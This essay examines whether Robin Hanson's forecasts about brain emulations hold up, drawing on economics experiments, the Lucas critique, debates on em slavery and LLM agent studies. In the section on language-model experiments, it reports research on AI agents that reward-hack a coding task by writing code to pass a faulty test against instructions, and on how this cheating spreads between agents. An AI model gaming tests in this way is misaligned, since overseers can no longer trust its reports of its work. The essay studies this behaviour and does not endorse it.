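| Tea doubles in price | \$100 | \$10 | \$4 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Tea doubles, with compensation | \$150 | \$10 | \$4 | 7.5 | 18.75 |

In the last row, the shopper gets enough extra money to buy the old average basket at the new prices. Tea purchases still fall, so the loss of buying power cannot be the whole explanation.

Peck shows that the shares need not be equally likely, but his formula assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes. If the higher price made tea fashionable and raised the average share from 40% to 90%, purchases would rise from 8 units to 9. Arithmetic alone guarantees only that nobody with \$100 can buy more than 10 units at \$10 each.

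This weaker guarantee is still useful for poor ems. If an em earns \$2.06 an hour and spends \$2 of it on hardware, a 10% rise in hardware prices forces it to run at least 6% less, whatever its preferences.

*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, questions whether budgets belong with arithmetic. It argues that they are facts about institutions, since something has to stop people from spending money they don't have. If a clan paid its members' bills, only the clan's budget would limit what they bought. The post adds that if shoppers choosing at random produce ordinary demand curves, those curves cannot show what makes people better off. So a forecaster can use Becker's result to predict what ems would buy, but not whether they would be content.

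Becker's result also covers only changes that remove options. On Econlib, Marcus Shera gives the example of a pedestrian who can either give a mugger his wallet or keep walking. The threat of being shot makes walking on more dangerous but still possible, so a pedestrian who chose at random would walk on as often as if there were no mugger. Similarly, expensive hardware would limit every em's options, but a penalty for illegal copying would deter only ems that thought ahead. We therefore need to know more about ems' psychology to predict the effects of their laws than to predict their spending.

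### Survival without intention

Becker treated producers differently. A firm cannot lose money forever, so a fall in price drives some firms out of business even if their owners never calculate anything. Armen Alchian had developed this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had gas stations. Soon the only cars still moving would be on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the gas stations moved to another road, some of the stranded drivers would start moving again, and traffic would change even though no driver had changed route.

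Similarly, an economist who knows which conditions make a firm profitable can predict what the surviving firms will be like without knowing whether they succeeded by calculation, imitation or luck. Murray (2024) applies this to housing in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, arguing that it doesn't matter whether landowners understand the value of waiting, because the market leaves land with those who wait.

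Hanson's forecasts about spurs and low wages have this form, so they have the same limits. Survivors only have to do well enough to stay in business, so their survival doesn't show that they use the best possible method. Selection also needs conditions to last. If the gas moved to a new road every hour, current traffic would be a poor guide to tomorrow's.

Hanson extends the argument from firms to human nature in his reply to Alexander. He reasons that our behaviors and mental abilities arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so a competitive em economy would repair and reuse them instead of starting again. He also told Fitch that he expects practices such as swearing to continue even when nobody fully understands where they came from.

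That is a reasonable default, but past success shows only that a trait was useful under past conditions. We also can't easily judge how dependable the forecast is until we know why people swear. Ems would inherit swearing if it comes from the way brains handle pain and anger, but they might lose the habit if it depends on the taboos of particular societies and those taboos disappeared.

### Markets without clever traders

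Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much markets depend on the minds of traders. Their 1993 paper studied double auctions, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. The work began in a course Sunder taught on computer trading, as he describes in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023). Twelve people, mostly business students, traded as six buyers and six sellers. Each seller knew only their own costs, and each buyer knew only what the goods were worth to them. Supply and demand theory predicted a price of \$82 to \$86, and the traders' prices soon settled close to that range.

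Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with twelve copies of a one-line program. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and \$200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and the value of the good. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Yet they achieved about 99% of the greatest possible gains from trade, almost exactly the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in the software and found none that changed the result.

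The rule against losing trades cannot explain this by itself. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers, who value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best trades pair the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 with the sellers at 1, 3 and 5, for a total gain of 15. If each buyer instead trades with the seller in the same position on the list, nobody loses money, but the total gain is only 5.

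The market's rules make better matches more likely, because buyers who value the good highly tend to bid more and the highest bid gets priority. Sunder calculates how much each rule contributes when supply and demand are as unfavorable as possible. Without a price system, expected efficiency can fall to zero. Binding bids and priority for the highest bidder raise the minimum to 75%, and allowing sellers to post asks as well raises it to 81%.

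In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute two of the original claims. First, they find that the programs' prices do not converge. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for other programs that used past trades to estimate how likely an offer was to succeed, so stable prices seem to require some learning.

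Gjerstad and Shachat also object that Gode and Sunder described the limit on bids as a budget that the market imposes. A budget stops a buyer from spending more money than she has, but the program stops her from paying more than the good is worth to her, which no market organizer could know. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the programs have a minimum of rationality built in. Sunder concedes much of this in his recent account by assuming that traders have "the judgment to avoid losses". When Gode and Sunder removed the limit, prices swung wildly and efficiency was low.

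These experiments support placing institutions above psychology, but only for minds that meet the minimum. Ems with odd tastes could probably trade computing time efficiently under good rules, though prices might jump around if they learned slowly. The experiments are weaker evidence about em wages, because most employers don't hire through double auctions.

They also expose a weakness in Hanson's main tool. In equilibrium theory, a legal price ceiling above the market price should have no effect, yet such ceilings do affect prices in laboratory markets. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) found that random traders reproduce many, but not all, of these effects. A forecaster who knows only the equilibrium of an em market could therefore miss effects of the market's rules.

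### Findings that did not carry over

Psychologists have a poor record of checking whether their results hold elsewhere. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan noted that 96% of the subjects in a survey of leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. They reviewed comparisons across societies and found that these subjects were often unusual.

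Even simple perception varied. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly affected. Fairness also varied in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In fifteen small-scale societies that Henrich and other researchers had studied earlier, average offers ranged from 26% to 58% and tended to be higher where people traded more in markets.

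So a result that looks like human nature may partly reflect the institutions people grew up with. This is the main reason to put psychology last, since many of its findings fail if either the mind or its surroundings change. Its findings would fit ems fairly well at first, because many ems would be copies of highly educated people from rich countries, much like the usual subjects of psychology studies. But Hanson told Fitch that employers would soon prefer younger originals, so most ems would remember a human childhood followed by a much longer life as an em. Findings about fatigue may survive this change in experience better than findings about fairness.

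Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that there can be no scientific theory of where history is going. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, since anyone who could would know it already. Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend may last for centuries and then end when the conditions behind it change, so it gives no basis for unconditional prediction.

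Hanson's extrapolation from past growth eras is open to this objection because he projects a trend without establishing its cause. Most of his other arguments are less open to it. Popper accepted predictions about what would happen under stated conditions, and his example was that a government cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and also reduce the cost of living. The prediction that wages will fall if copying workers is cheap and unrestricted has the same form.

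But the conditions have to last long enough for the prediction to come true. Ems would do centuries of research in a calendar year, and Hanson assumes that for most of that time nobody learns how to redesign minds, which is itself a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Economists face a similar problem on a smaller scale because, as Robert Lucas argued in 1976, people may change their behavior when a government changes its policy.

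### Whether competition makes institutions efficient

Hanson often assumes that strong competition will lead ems to adopt better institutions than ours, which is a stronger claim than that unprofitable firms will fail. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander calls this "a dangerous assumption for futurology". He compares it to the engineer John Watkins's 1900 forecast that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient.

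English spelling has survived because no writer can gain much by improving it alone. Someone who drops the letter C saves little effort and confuses readers, so competition among writers protects the old spelling. The same problem affects other shared standards, such as currencies and legal systems. Competition can improve a practice much more easily when one firm or clan can adopt the improvement alone and keep the benefit. A company that forecast its sales better would profit even if no rival copied its method.

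Prediction markets inside companies are of this second type, so the comparison with spelling is weaker there than Alexander suggests. Managers might block a market that threatened their authority, but their company would lose ground to rivals that used one. Hanson's assumption is less convincing for city governments. He expects only a few large em cities, so selection would have few alternatives to act on, even if ems experience a thousand years of it.

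It is also hard to know which institutions are efficient. Like Baum, Alexander thinks the em world's prediction markets showcase Hanson's own ideas, and he credits Hanson with inventing them. Hanson recalls on Overcoming Bias that he first promoted them as "idea futures", a way to reform how scientists deal with controversies. The book also recommends combinatorial auctions, which let people bid on bundles of goods.

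The premise that competition favors efficiency doesn't determine which institution will win, so each forecaster has to supply a candidate and will probably think first of one they already admire. Someone who believed in worker cooperatives could use the same premise to predict an em world full of them. An institution can be efficient even if its inventor recommends it, but the forecast would be more credible if economists with different tastes independently chose prediction markets, or if firms that used them had consistently outgrown their competitors.

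Recent history gives Hanson some support. In Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, the host Ryan Bourne remarks that platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket have taken off in recent years, so an idea Hanson was promoting decades ago has reached a large public. But the em forecast is about using markets to guide decisions, and people can enjoy betting on an election without their employers doing that. A commenter on Overcoming Bias offered easier divorce as another social innovation that spread quickly. That example shows that institutions can change within decades, but not that competition led to the more efficient one.

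### Why ems might still have cities

Hanson's prediction that ems would crowd into cities is a hard test of the four-way sorting, because cities exist for several reasons. His earlier disputes with Baum and Caplan did not settle which of those reasons would remain if most meetings were virtual.

Some familiar evidence depends on historical circumstances. Western cities grew as industry did, but in McKinsey's *What's the future for cities in the postpandemic world?*, the urban economist Edward Glaeser regards the link as peculiar to that moment in history. He says that heavy industry does not need urban density and is a bad match for it. Em factories could therefore multiply without em cities growing around them.

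Hanson's strongest reason was signal delay. If a signal has to go out and back within an em's reaction time, the greatest comfortable distance between two ems is

15,000 km ÷ speed relative to a human.

At human speed, the distance across which people can talk comfortably covers most of the Earth, so they can hold video calls between continents. For ems running at a thousand times human speed, it shrinks to 15 km. But at a hundred times human speed, which would suit an economy that doubled once a year, it would be 150 km, enough to include several separate towns.

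Even at the higher speed, delay only limits the distance between ems who talk to each other often. It doesn't explain why a city would have a billion residents, since a thousand small towns would serve their residents equally well if each contained everyone they needed to talk to. Large cities need some further advantage, and urban economists usually name three: residents can share expensive facilities, find suitable partners and employees more easily, and learn from one another.

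Copying would weaken the second of these reasons. Human employers benefit from a large city because a rare specialist is more likely to live there. An em employer could order a copy of the specialist and run it next door, so a small town could have the same range of skills as a large one. Sharing power plants, cooling and repair crews would still matter, though some of that is a reason to put machines close together, not minds. Learning may be the strongest remaining reason. Copies of one specialist start out identical but learn different things afterward, and an em who wanted to keep up with what the others learned would have to be near enough to talk to them.

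Even with less travel congestion, crowding would have limits. Em hardware gives off heat, and removing it gets harder as the machines are packed more densely. Cheap electronic travel would also let an em move to another city for a project and leave afterward, which would make living in a small city less of a disadvantage.

If ems run fast, those who work together would therefore probably live close together. Hanson also expects a few very large cities, but this is less certain because the benefits of city size would have to keep growing even after employers can copy any worker they need.

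## Whether human behavior predicts the behavior of digital minds

Studies of human behavior record what people do under the rules they live with. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that people change their behavior when the rules change, so forecasts based on behavior under the old rules go wrong. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Ems would be an extreme case, because they would face new rules and employers would also choose which people to copy.

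### The Lucas critique

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. In simplified form, such a model is

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance),

where θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists changed the policy and kept F and θ the same. But F and θ summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change θ as well.

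One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected them to last forever. A firm that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy now. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% yearly depreciation, he calculated that a frequent but brief credit could stimulate investment about seven times as much as the standard method predicted. If the credit lasted one year on average and then stopped for five, it was about 4.5 times as much.

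Lucas still thought economists could predict the effects of stable, well-understood rules, but only by starting from the decision people faced instead of the habit it had produced. Hanson sometimes works this way. In a passage quoted in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he cites research showing that people stay loyal to brands for a long time, and takes it as weak evidence that ems will too. He then adjusts this finding for the ems' different situation, noting that clans would buy as a group and that better-informed buyers are less attached to brands.

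Such adjustments are not enough if the people who are copied differ from the people who were studied. Suppose a survey finds that 99 people in 100 would refuse a certain contract. If employers copied only the hundredth person, nearly every em would accept it, even though no one's preferences had changed. A forecaster therefore needs to know about unusual people, but most studies report averages. The forecaster also has to guess which unusual people employers would want to copy.

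### Docile slaves or ambitious workers

Caplan guesses that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans. On Econlib, he describes them as humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also expects employers to own the copies. Hanson took him to mean that all ems would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan corrected him on Econlib, writing that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality."

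Caplan argues that most people would have little sympathy for ems because they would not see them as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what conditions the copies lived in, and could enslave them. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know how much each one can do. Copying would solve that problem, because an employer could make a few dozen copies, threaten their lives to see what they achieved, and then punish any later copy that did worse. He sees little reason for human control to end, because ems bred for docility would not organize a rebellion.

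Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore either be volunteers who expected decent treatment as ems or be killed against their will. This makes slavery less likely at the start but does not guarantee that later employers would keep the promises made to the volunteers.

The two also disagree about what makes workers productive. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that none of the dozens of productivity articles he used for his book claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Caplan argues in his first critique that modern employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb. This argument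 applies the Lucas critique to labor, since studies of free workers cannot show who would produce the most if nobody could leave.

Hanson therefore read some of the research on slavery and summarized it in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Owners controlled every action and enforced orders with pain mainly in simple work, such as rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. They gave more freedom, and sometimes a share of the income, to domestic slaves and to those whose jobs needed judgment or care. Other slaves worked off a debt or were ransomed. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks ordinary debt would serve employers better than full control. He grants that some jobs might suit slavery and that, if the law allowed it, copies of a single productive slave could fill them all.

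He found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves. In personality research, docility is part of a trait called passivity, which correlates with neuroticism and agreeableness. Neurotic people tend to be less productive. Caplan answered on Econlib that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend less on frightening them. Owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. This practice is good evidence that owners valued obedience, but it doesn't show that they wanted workers without personalities.

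In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) found several errors in the summary. Hanson had written that slaves were about 10% of the population of the US South, but Hansen gives figures of at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also wrote that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Some estimates are that low, but in interviews conducted by African Americans, as many as 10% of former slaves reported a white father. Hansen knows of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery. He also objects to Hanson's suggestion that failures in credit markets may have kept owners from converting slavery into debt, since well-developed credit markets financed the purchase of slaves. But those loans went to buyers, so they don't show that slaves could have borrowed to free themselves.

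The population figures matter most for ems. Slaves were a majority in South Carolina, although Hanson argued that they were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and that ancient society never came close to what Caplan describes. Slavery can evidently become the main form of labor where the law permits it and the work suits it, so Hanson's case depends on em work being less suited to slavery.

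Peter McCluskey, commenting on Econlib, noted that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' time, about as often as the owners of sailing ships saw crews on the longest voyages. Owners could appoint fast ems as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers.

The other reason is that slavery would save employers very little. Caplan argues that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers do, because free workers can threaten to quit, which keeps their wages up. But Hanson forecasts that competition would already have pushed free ems' wages down to subsistence. If a free em earns \$2.06 an hour and its hardware costs \$2, an owner who pays only for hardware saves 6 cents, or about 3%. Slavery would lose money if it reduced output by more than 3%, or if guarding the slave cost more than 6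 cents an hour. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made a similar argument. Slavery could still be profitable in routine jobs where fear makes people work harder.

### Five random pages

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and that at least 90% of its details are wrong if employers copy robot-like people and enslave them. As a rough test of that claim, he checked five pages (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336) that a random number generator chose from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology.

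On Bet On It, Caplan admitted he didn't quite know how to score the result, though he was inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong". In his recount on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sorts the 23 passages Caplan quoted as follows.

| Page | Main subjects | Passages | Caplan accepts | Caplan disputes because ems would be docile | Caplan disputes for other reasons | Hanson sets aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
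| 189 | Growth and innovation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 216 | Crime, disease and cities | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 241 | Clans and their jobs | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 304 | Identity, brands and illness | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 336 | Biological humans | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 23 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Hanson set aside four passages and counted the other 19. Caplan disputed 12 of those, or 63%. Hanson puts the figure at 31% when he leaves out the six disputes about docility.

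On page 189, Caplan agreed that successful teams of ems could be copied whole and would quickly displace weaker firms. He disputed the claim that most innovation would come from many small improvements, because ems copied from a few people might all think alike. On page 216, Hanson wrote that well-designed computers can be secure from theft, assault and disease. Caplan asked why computer viruses would not trouble ems the way germs trouble humans. Hanson pointed to operating systems that engineers can mathematically prove are secure.

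Caplan disagrees with most of page 304 of Hanson's *The Age of Em* because he assumes ems would be docile. Hanson expects ems from large clans to feel secure in their identity because they can talk to billions of near-twins. He also suggests that ems, who never get physically ill, might plead temporary mental illness to escape an obligation. Caplan replies that robot-like ems would identify with their owners and would not make excuses for anything.

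The final score depends heavily on how one counts. Caplan accepted three of his seven passages only as "Very vague, but ok". Without those three, he disputed 12 of 16, or 75%. But Hanson's 31% may still overstate how much they disagree about things other than docility. Caplan disputed two more passages at least partly because he expects docile slaves. One says that product variety will fall, and the other says that humans will come to own only a small share of all wealth. Dropping these disputes as well leaves four. Caplan also accepted one passage, about ems leaving humans their property, only because he expects ems to be docile. Counting that as a dispute gives 5 of 19, or 26%.

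Five pages are too few to measure how much of the book depends on docility, but all six disputes that Hanson attributed to docility came from the two pages about clans and personal identity rather than the pages about growth and cities. The choice of whom to copy therefore seems to matter most for claims about how ems feel and organize themselves. Claims about how fast successful firms spread can be true even if assumptions about the workers' personalities are badly wrong.

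### Small changes to the brain

Even if employers copied ambitious, sociable people, they might then alter the copies. Hanson allows for small tweaks to em brains, and Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that a few of these would be enough to remove most of what makes ems human. His first example is stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but can harm their health and cause addiction. An em has no body to harm, and its owner could replace a damaged mind with a saved copy. Engineers could also apply the drug's effect to one part of the brain and switch it off at will. Alexander expects employers to keep every worker on it, leaving ems unable to let their minds wander.

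His second example is control of the brain's reward centers. An em who could reward itself by pressing a switch would not need leisure. If its boss held the switch, it would want whatever the boss wanted. Alexander considers this worse than slavery. He thinks ems with both changes would behave so much like ordinary software that it would hardly matter that they began as people.

Engineers wouldn't need to understand the brain to find such changes. Alexander points out that they could run randomized trials on thousands of identical copies and reload any that went wrong. Hanson's premise that brains are too complicated to redesign is therefore only a weak reason to rule out such changes.

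Inventors would also have a strong incentive to look for ways to improve ems. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander noted that an inventor needs to improve only one em, whose copies can then take over an industry and pay a license fee. If hardware costs \$2 an hour, an em earning \$2.06 an hour has 6 cents left after paying for it. A change that cut processing costs by 10% would save 20 cents an hour, more than three times that amount.

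Hanson again answers that apparent distractions can be useful. A wandering mind, for example, can notice problems and opportunities that a mind focused on the current task would miss. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics. Hanson claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era, and he offers no assurances about the long term.

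This argument is good for ems with long careers but weaker for spurs. A spur that exists for an hour to finish a known task has little reason to engage in office politics, and its employer can start another copy if the first misses something. Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be spurs. So even if he is right about managers and designers, studies of human workers might not apply to most of the workforce.

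### Copies that act as one

Copying could also change how ems treat one another without any change to their brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes groups of related ems whose members willingly die for the group's shared aims. He expects such superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market.

Shulman starts with productivity, estimating that replacing tired copies with rested ones, as in the example of the em surgeon, might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. This replacement works best if the copies don't mind being deleted. A superorganism could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best ones and delete the others. It could learn what a saved em was loyal to by testing copies in staged situations. If every copy reverted to the saved state after a short time, none would live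 long enough to change its loyalties.

Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable to them. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman argues that once wages were near subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage would let the groups that accepted deletion outbid everyone else for computers.

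In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that ems would have to give up useful skills to keep their values the same. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single saved em loses that knowledge, and the em that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also thinks contracts and property can provide most of the benefits of shared values. For example, an em could agree before being copied that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. He infers from history that people share values closely in small teams but much less in nations.

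Hanson makes a good case against a superorganism that runs the world. He is less convincing about smaller ones, since he concedes that ems may coordinate on a somewhat larger scale than people do and expects identical copies to do whole ranges of tasks. If a clan of a million did act as one, findings about office politics and pay disputes would not describe what happened inside it, though findings about competition between firms might still describe how it dealt with other clans. In Shulman's example, a nation of ordinary people would not start a war that it expected to win at the cost of 90% of its population, but a superorganism might, because it could replace the dead with copies.

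### Experiments with language models

There are no ems to test, but language models are digital minds that anyone can copy. Researchers have put them through experiments designed for people, in which each AI agent is a copy of a language model that makes a participant's decisions.

Experimental asset markets are a good test because people reliably misprice assets in them. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had agents trade an asset worth 14 units over 30 periods. They ran 19 human markets and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each of its markets. The average human price typically differed from the true value by about 21 units, more than the asset was worth. The typical error was under one unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about five for the older GPT-3.5. The models' strategies also varied less than the humans' did.

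That might suggest that AI traders are simply more rational than people, but later experiments gave other results. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six traders predict next period's price for 50 periods. The price is

(average prediction + 3) ÷ 1.05.

If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, the asset's true value. If everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so optimistic predictions nearly come true. Human traders had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Of the 15 models, five formed bubbles, three priced the asset at or very near its true value, and seven did neither. Qwen3-14B, the model that most resembled people, formed bubbles in about seven periods, while people took about sixteen. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also reports bubbles and crashes in the average prices of language-model markets.

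Mixing the models made markets harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, and bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. They also placed Gemini-3-Flash, which always predicted the true value of 60 among its own copies, with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash then stopped predicting the true value, began to follow the trend, and made price swings larger. A forecaster who had watched it only among its own copies would have expected it to calm the market, so the problem Lucas described in people also arose with this model.

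Cooperation varies as much as trading does. In a public goods game, players choose how many tokens to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally. Everyone does best if all contribute, but each player gains by contributing nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, or a group whose members could not. The table compares three of the models with people in an earlier experiment.

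| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed about as much as people but hardly ever punished anyone. A forecaster who looked only at contributions would wrongly expect a group of Llama agents to keep order the way a human group does. The model o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, mostly took advantage of others.

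Models can also differ from people in how their behavior changes over time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round game with six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less as the rounds pass. At every size, the models gave the same amount or more as the rounds passed, and they did not turn selfish in the last round, even when told it was the last. Teo also cites a comparison of 25 models in which the models did turn selfish at the end. In that comparison, the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as much as the least cooperative.

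A change can affect LLM agents in the same direction as humans but by a different amount. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents contributed about 60% of their money when everyone could see who gave what, and about 35% otherwise. Making contributions visible raised human contributions by only 6 percentage points.

The largest of these studies, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models to examine how cheating spreads. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so an honest program failed it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared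 with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid connects this to research showing that people are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, which supports this connection. But approval can't be the whole explanation, since most agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. They also learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. All the participants were AI agents, so the comparison with people relies on earlier studies of different tasks.

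Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So findings about human conformity predicted the behavior of most of the models Vaid tested.

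These experiments are only partial evidence about ems. A language model is trained on human writing and then trained further to give answers that people rate highly. It can reproduce what people say about fairness or bubbles without having the drives behind human behavior, and its training data may include descriptions of the experiment. An em would have a particular person's memories, fears and habits, so it should repeat that person's behavior more closely than a language model would, at least at first. A model's failure to act like a human therefore does not show that an em would fail too.

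The experiments are more relevant to how identical minds behave together, which human studies can hardly address. Saxena and colleagues found that copies of a single model produced the same kind of market in nearly every run, so a clan of ems might all make the same mistake at once. But ems would keep learning, while the models in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights and carried over only what was in their current conversation. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those shown an accepted cheat on the first one broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. An em that had picked up a bad habit would keep it, unless its clan restored an earlier copy and lost everything the em had learned since.

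## Applying the method to AI that is not a copied brain

The language models in those experiments are digital minds that were not copied from brains. Hanson's book leaves such minds out because he expected engineers to emulate brains within about a century and to take much longer to build human-level AI from scratch. Even if he had the order wrong, much of the book could still be useful, provided its conclusions don't depend on the workers being copies of people.

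### The premise that emulation comes first

Hanson based the order largely on conversations. According to Slate Star Codex, he informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own field had come in the past twenty years. They typically said it had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

In his 2016 review, Alexander objected that Hanson held AI and brain emulation to different standards. For AI, Hanson preferred his own conversations with researchers to surveys of hundreds of them, whose estimates for human-level AI were generally under 50 years. For brain emulation, he seemed to have asked no neuroscientists and cited a few hopeful articles by futurists. Hanson also argued that more funding would speed AI up only a little, but his evidence was a study of government spending on crop research.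 Alexander added that emulation researchers were still struggling to simulate a tiny worm, and that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the living version. For example, car engines don't imitate muscles and power plants don't imitate metabolism.

Alexander was right that trained models would come before brain emulations. As of December 2026, trained models do a great deal of skilled work, including programming and mathematics, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

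The funding argument failed too. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, trace the sources of progress in language models from 2014 to 2023. Better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, and more efficient hardware had the effect of another 45-fold increase. Most of the improvement came from spending more on computing power. Researchers who looked back over the previous twenty years could not have seen the effect of this spending, because it had not happened yet.

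Trained AI could still fall short of some human abilities for a long time. But Hanson's 1994 argument depended on human labor being scarce when the first ems appeared, because that scarcity would make copying a lawyer profitable. An em that arrived now would have to compete with software that already does part of a lawyer's job.

### What needed a brain

The table sorts some of Hanson's conclusions by what they require.

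| Conclusion about ems | Requirement | Does it apply to trained AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The price of common work falls toward the cost of hardware | Cheap copying of trained workers | Yes |
| The economy grows much faster | Factories that can make workers | Yes, if robots can do physical work |
| Biological humans live on investments | Cheap substitutes for labor, and secure property | Yes, on the same conditions |
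| Workers who collaborate run close together | High speed and frequent conversation | Only for some kinds of work |
| Workers take breaks and eventually retire | Minds that tire and age | No |
| Workers marry and hold farmer-like values | Human motives and upbringing | No |

Hanson treated the economic conclusions as more general. When he announced a formal model of wages, growth and population in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the model covered "uploads or AIs".

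But even the wage argument changes. An em has to agree to be copied, so Hanson had to explain why willing ems would come to outnumber reluctant ones. A company that owns a trained model can run as many copies as it can pay for without the model's agreement, and it keeps whatever they earn. The company can also retrain the model, so Hanson's premise that engineers can make only small tweaks to a brain doesn't carry over. A study of how one model behaves may therefore not apply to its successor.

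### AI as accumulated software

Hanson planned a second study, similar in scale to the em book. The 2015 George Mason University proposal *AI As Software Broad Analysis* describes three years of work on a world where human-level AI comes from steadily accumulating software tools and no single organization dominates. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the work, which had a budget of \$264,525 for 2016 to 2019.

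Hanson would spend the first year collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how productive programmers are. In the second year, he would use those models to describe near-human AI and derive the consequences for society. In the third, he would write up the results, perhaps as another book.

There is no data on how an unknown AI will behave, so the proposal looks for regularities in decades of records on software projects instead of in the human brain. But today's leading models did not develop as the proposal assumed. They get most of their abilities from large training runs, not from programmers adding one tool after another, so records of what it costs to write code cover only part of what it costs to make them.

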